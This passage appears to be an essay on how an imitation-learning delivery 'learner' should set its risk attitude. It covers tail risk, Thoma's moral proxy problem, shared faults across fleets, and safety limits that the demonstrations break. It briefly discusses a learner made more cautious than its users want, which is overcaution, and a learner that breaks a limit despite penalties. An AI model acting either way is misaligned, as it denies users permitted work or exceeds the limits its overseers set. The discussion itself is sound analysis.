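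How much harm this default does depends on which attitudes count as reasonable. Suppose the most cautious reasonable attitude is the tail-averse courier's. Taking the main road costs a risk-neutral courier 3.2 per trip, while taking the shortcut is only as bad for the tail-averse courier as paying an extra 1 for certain. The bolder default then does less harm. If minimising CVaR at the worst 10% also counts as reasonable, the shortcut is as bad for a courier who does this as paying an extra 22, and the cautious default looks much better.

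Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the default counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of missing a gain. They argue that treating the first as more important already assumes strong risk aversion. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also describes an argument that gambling for someone can be permissible if it gives them a chance at a minimally decent life. For example, a patient who will die unless a medicine arrives within the hour would presumably want the courier to take the shortcut if no other route is fast enough.

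Choosing for many people at once adds another difficulty. Mogensen objects to using a cautious default for future generations, partly because it is unclear how to combine different people's interests while respecting their attitudes to risk. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) linked taking risks for one person to distributing benefits and burdens across several, and used the link to develop principles for cases where people's risk attitudes are known and cases where they are not.

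The philosopher Luc Bovens goes further, holding that people are allowed to choose more cautiously for others than the others would for themselves, even when they know the others' attitudes. His reason is that the people choosing are responsible for the result and have to live with it. This applies less clearly to a learner, which has no such burden, although its designers might. Bovens's view also raises the question, pressed in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, of why a decision-maker who is allowed to be more cautious than the person affected is not also allowed to be bolder.

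None of these arguments depends on how well the learner drives. Its lower skill is a separate reason for caution, but it raises the chance of a collision without changing how risk-averse the learner should be. A learner that copies a risk-neutral attitude and knows that its collision rate is 12% already takes the main road, so making it more risk-averse would count the same danger twice.

The learner may not know its own collision rate. If it has 2 collisions in 50 test trips, the estimated rate is 4%, which favours the shortcut, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 12%, which favours the main road. Being cautious here means allowing for error in the estimate. This is reasonable even when the courier is risk-neutral, because the courier's willingness to take a known 5% risk is weak evidence about accepting a poorly measured one.

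Unfamiliar situations raise the same issue. The courier may have taken the risky shortcut because they knew its bends and traffic in detail. A learner that encounters ice for the first time has neither this knowledge nor any demonstration of what the courier would do.

The learner could hand control to a person, but that is safe only if the person has time to respond. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had replaced one automatic braking system with another that waited a second before braking hard, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the human driver take over. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact.

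### When one policy drives many vans

A human courier's mistake usually affects one van, but a fault in the learner may affect every van that runs the same software. Suppose 1,000 copies of the learner each make one trip a day by the shortcut and collide on 5% of trips, as the courier does. If the collisions are independent, the average cost per trip on the worst tenth of days is about 7.5. If a shared fault instead makes all 1,000 vans collide on one day in 20 and none on the others, the average cost per trip over all days is still 6.8, but the average on the worst tenth of days is 32.

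Less extreme faults can also be costly. Suppose a software update has a 10% chance of raising the collision rate to 32%, and otherwise the rate is 2%. The expected rate is again 5%. But if the update is faulty, the average cost is 21.9 per trip until somebody finds the fault, and running more trips does not lower that average.

Copies of a model share its attitude to risk as well as its faults. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six language models with 100 people on tasks involving drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They asked each participant to rate the danger before choosing an action, to separate risk attitude from risk perception. Five of the six models kept nearly the same ranking from cautious to bold across the three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest model on the drone task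 and the most cautious on the other two. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's.

If such models replaced many human decision-makers, some of the variety in human risk-taking could disappear unless developers restored it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 800 agents running the same model cautious, neutral or risky personas to create a range of attitudes. Matching each learner to its own user would also preserve some variety, which is a reason to defer to users that does not depend on any one user's rights. That variety would not protect against faults the learners share, such as a collision-detection error that affects cautious and bold vans alike.

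### Reasons to be bolder than the courier

The number of trips can also justify taking more risk. If the courier makes 60 independent trips by the shortcut, the average cost per trip in the worst 10% of such 60-trip runs is about 9.8, just below the main road's 10. For a single trip, the worst-10% average is 32. Someone choosing one route for all 60 trips should therefore take the shortcut, even if they care only about the worst 10% of total costs. A learner that copies the courier's caution on each trip separately will be too cautious for a company that runs thousands of trips.

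Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, develops this argument with a more serious example. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 versus 0.003). Thoma thinks a human driver could still reasonably stay in lane, to rule out killing two people.

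A designer who sets the rule for 100,000 independent cases would expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in lane and 200 if they change lanes. The chance that changing lanes leads to more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7%, so the cautious rule of staying in lane seems unreasonable from the designer's position.

Thoma calls the choice between these positions the moral proxy problem. If the car acts for its user, it should be able to share the user's caution, although many such cars will almost certainly cause more deaths in total. If it acts for its designer or a regulator, it should be risk-neutral in each case. Users then live with decisions they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over choices individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't think that sharing responsibility between user and designer avoids the problem, because the car can follow only one rule.

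The averaging argument depends on three conditions. The risks must be independent, as Thoma states, which rules out vans with a shared fault. The courier must also be able to survive the losses. If a single collision would put the courier out of business, the chance of completing 60 trips is under 5%, and the long-run average is irrelevant. Finally, the gains and losses must reach the same people. In the lane-changing example, a rule that saves 100 lives may reduce everyone's risk, since most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers. But the residents along the shortcut get no share of the delivery company's savings, so more trips only bring them more harm.

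A better reason for boldness is that excessive caution also harms people. A car that never merges holds up the traffic behind it, and other drivers may take risks to get past. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic is dangerous. A robot nurse that raises the alarm at every symptom takes nurses away from patients who need them. In the courier example, the main road has no bad outcomes only because its cost is fixed at 10. On real roads both choices carry tail risk, so a designer has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from acting.

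Developers may find this comparison hard to make fairly. A collision has an identifiable victim and may lead to a lawsuit, whereas delay usually harms many people slightly. A company concerned mainly with its own liability could therefore make a learner more cautious than its users or the public would want.

### Safety limits that demonstrations break

A designer can also set an explicit limit on risk. Suppose the delivery company requires the worst 10% of trips to cost no more than 20 on average. The courier's demonstrations exceed this limit, because always taking the shortcut gives an average of 32 for those trips.

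A learner can still use the shortcut sometimes. If it randomly chooses the shortcut on a fraction q of trips and takes the main road on the rest, the worst 10% of trips average 10 + 25q. With the shortcut on 40% of trips, the learner exactly meets the limit, and all its trips average 8.72.

This policy reduces risk by lowering the collision rate from 5% to 2% of all trips. But each time the learner picks the shortcut, the van still has a 5% chance of a collision, and that trip alone has a worst-10% average of 32. Whether the policy respects the company's intention depends on what the company meant by the limit.

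| What the limit of 20 applies to | How often the learner may take the shortcut |
|---|---|
| All trips together, before the learner picks a road | 40% of trips, at random |
| Trips by each road separately | Never |
| The average cost per trip over a day of five independent trips | Always (the worst 10% of days average 17.9) |
| All trips together, if the learner's collision rate is 12% | 17% of trips, at random |

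A limit over a whole day suits a company that wants to control its repair bills, but a limit for each road better protects the people who live along it, since they gain little when the learner uses another road on other days. The limit for each road should also take account of conditions the learner can observe. Suppose the collision rate on the shortcut is 2% on dry days, which are 80% of days, and 17% on wet ones. The worst 10% of shortcut trips have an average cost of 15.2 on dry days, which meets the limit, and 60 on wet days. A learner that takes the shortcut only on dry days has an average cost of 6.1, which is much lower than with a coin toss and also lower than the courier's 6.8.

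The wording also has to specify whose costs count and whose collision rate applies. It might say, "For each road and type of weather, the average cost of the worst 10% of trips, including damage to other people, must be no more than 20, calculated at the upper 95% confidence limit on the learner's own collision rate." This would stop the learner from relying on the courier's skill or on a short run of lucky tests.

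The learner should obey a limit that protects other people, however many demonstrations break it. The courier cannot waive the residents' protection by repeatedly ignoring the limit. Some methods try to infer safety limits from behaviour, but if trained on these recordings, they would treat the courier's violations as evidence that the real limit was higher.

The answer is less obvious if the courier set the limit for their own protection. The courier's stated limit then conflicts with their behavior, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that it is not entirely clear which an AI system should follow. The courier may have chosen 20 without knowing that the shortcut's figure is 32, or may use the shortcut out of habit and want the learner to do better. The company can show the courier both figures and ask. Until the courier answers, keeping to the limit is the safer choice even if it turns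 out to be wrong, because using only the main road adds an average of 3.2 per trip and the courier can easily reverse the decision.

Demonstrations can also show that a limit is unworkable. If roadworks close the main road, the only way left to deliver a parcel on a wet day breaks the limit. A learner whose training only penalises violations might take the shortcut despite the penalty. The company should decide in advance whether the learner should hold the parcel and tell the dispatcher, and which deliveries are urgent enough for a person to approve an exception.
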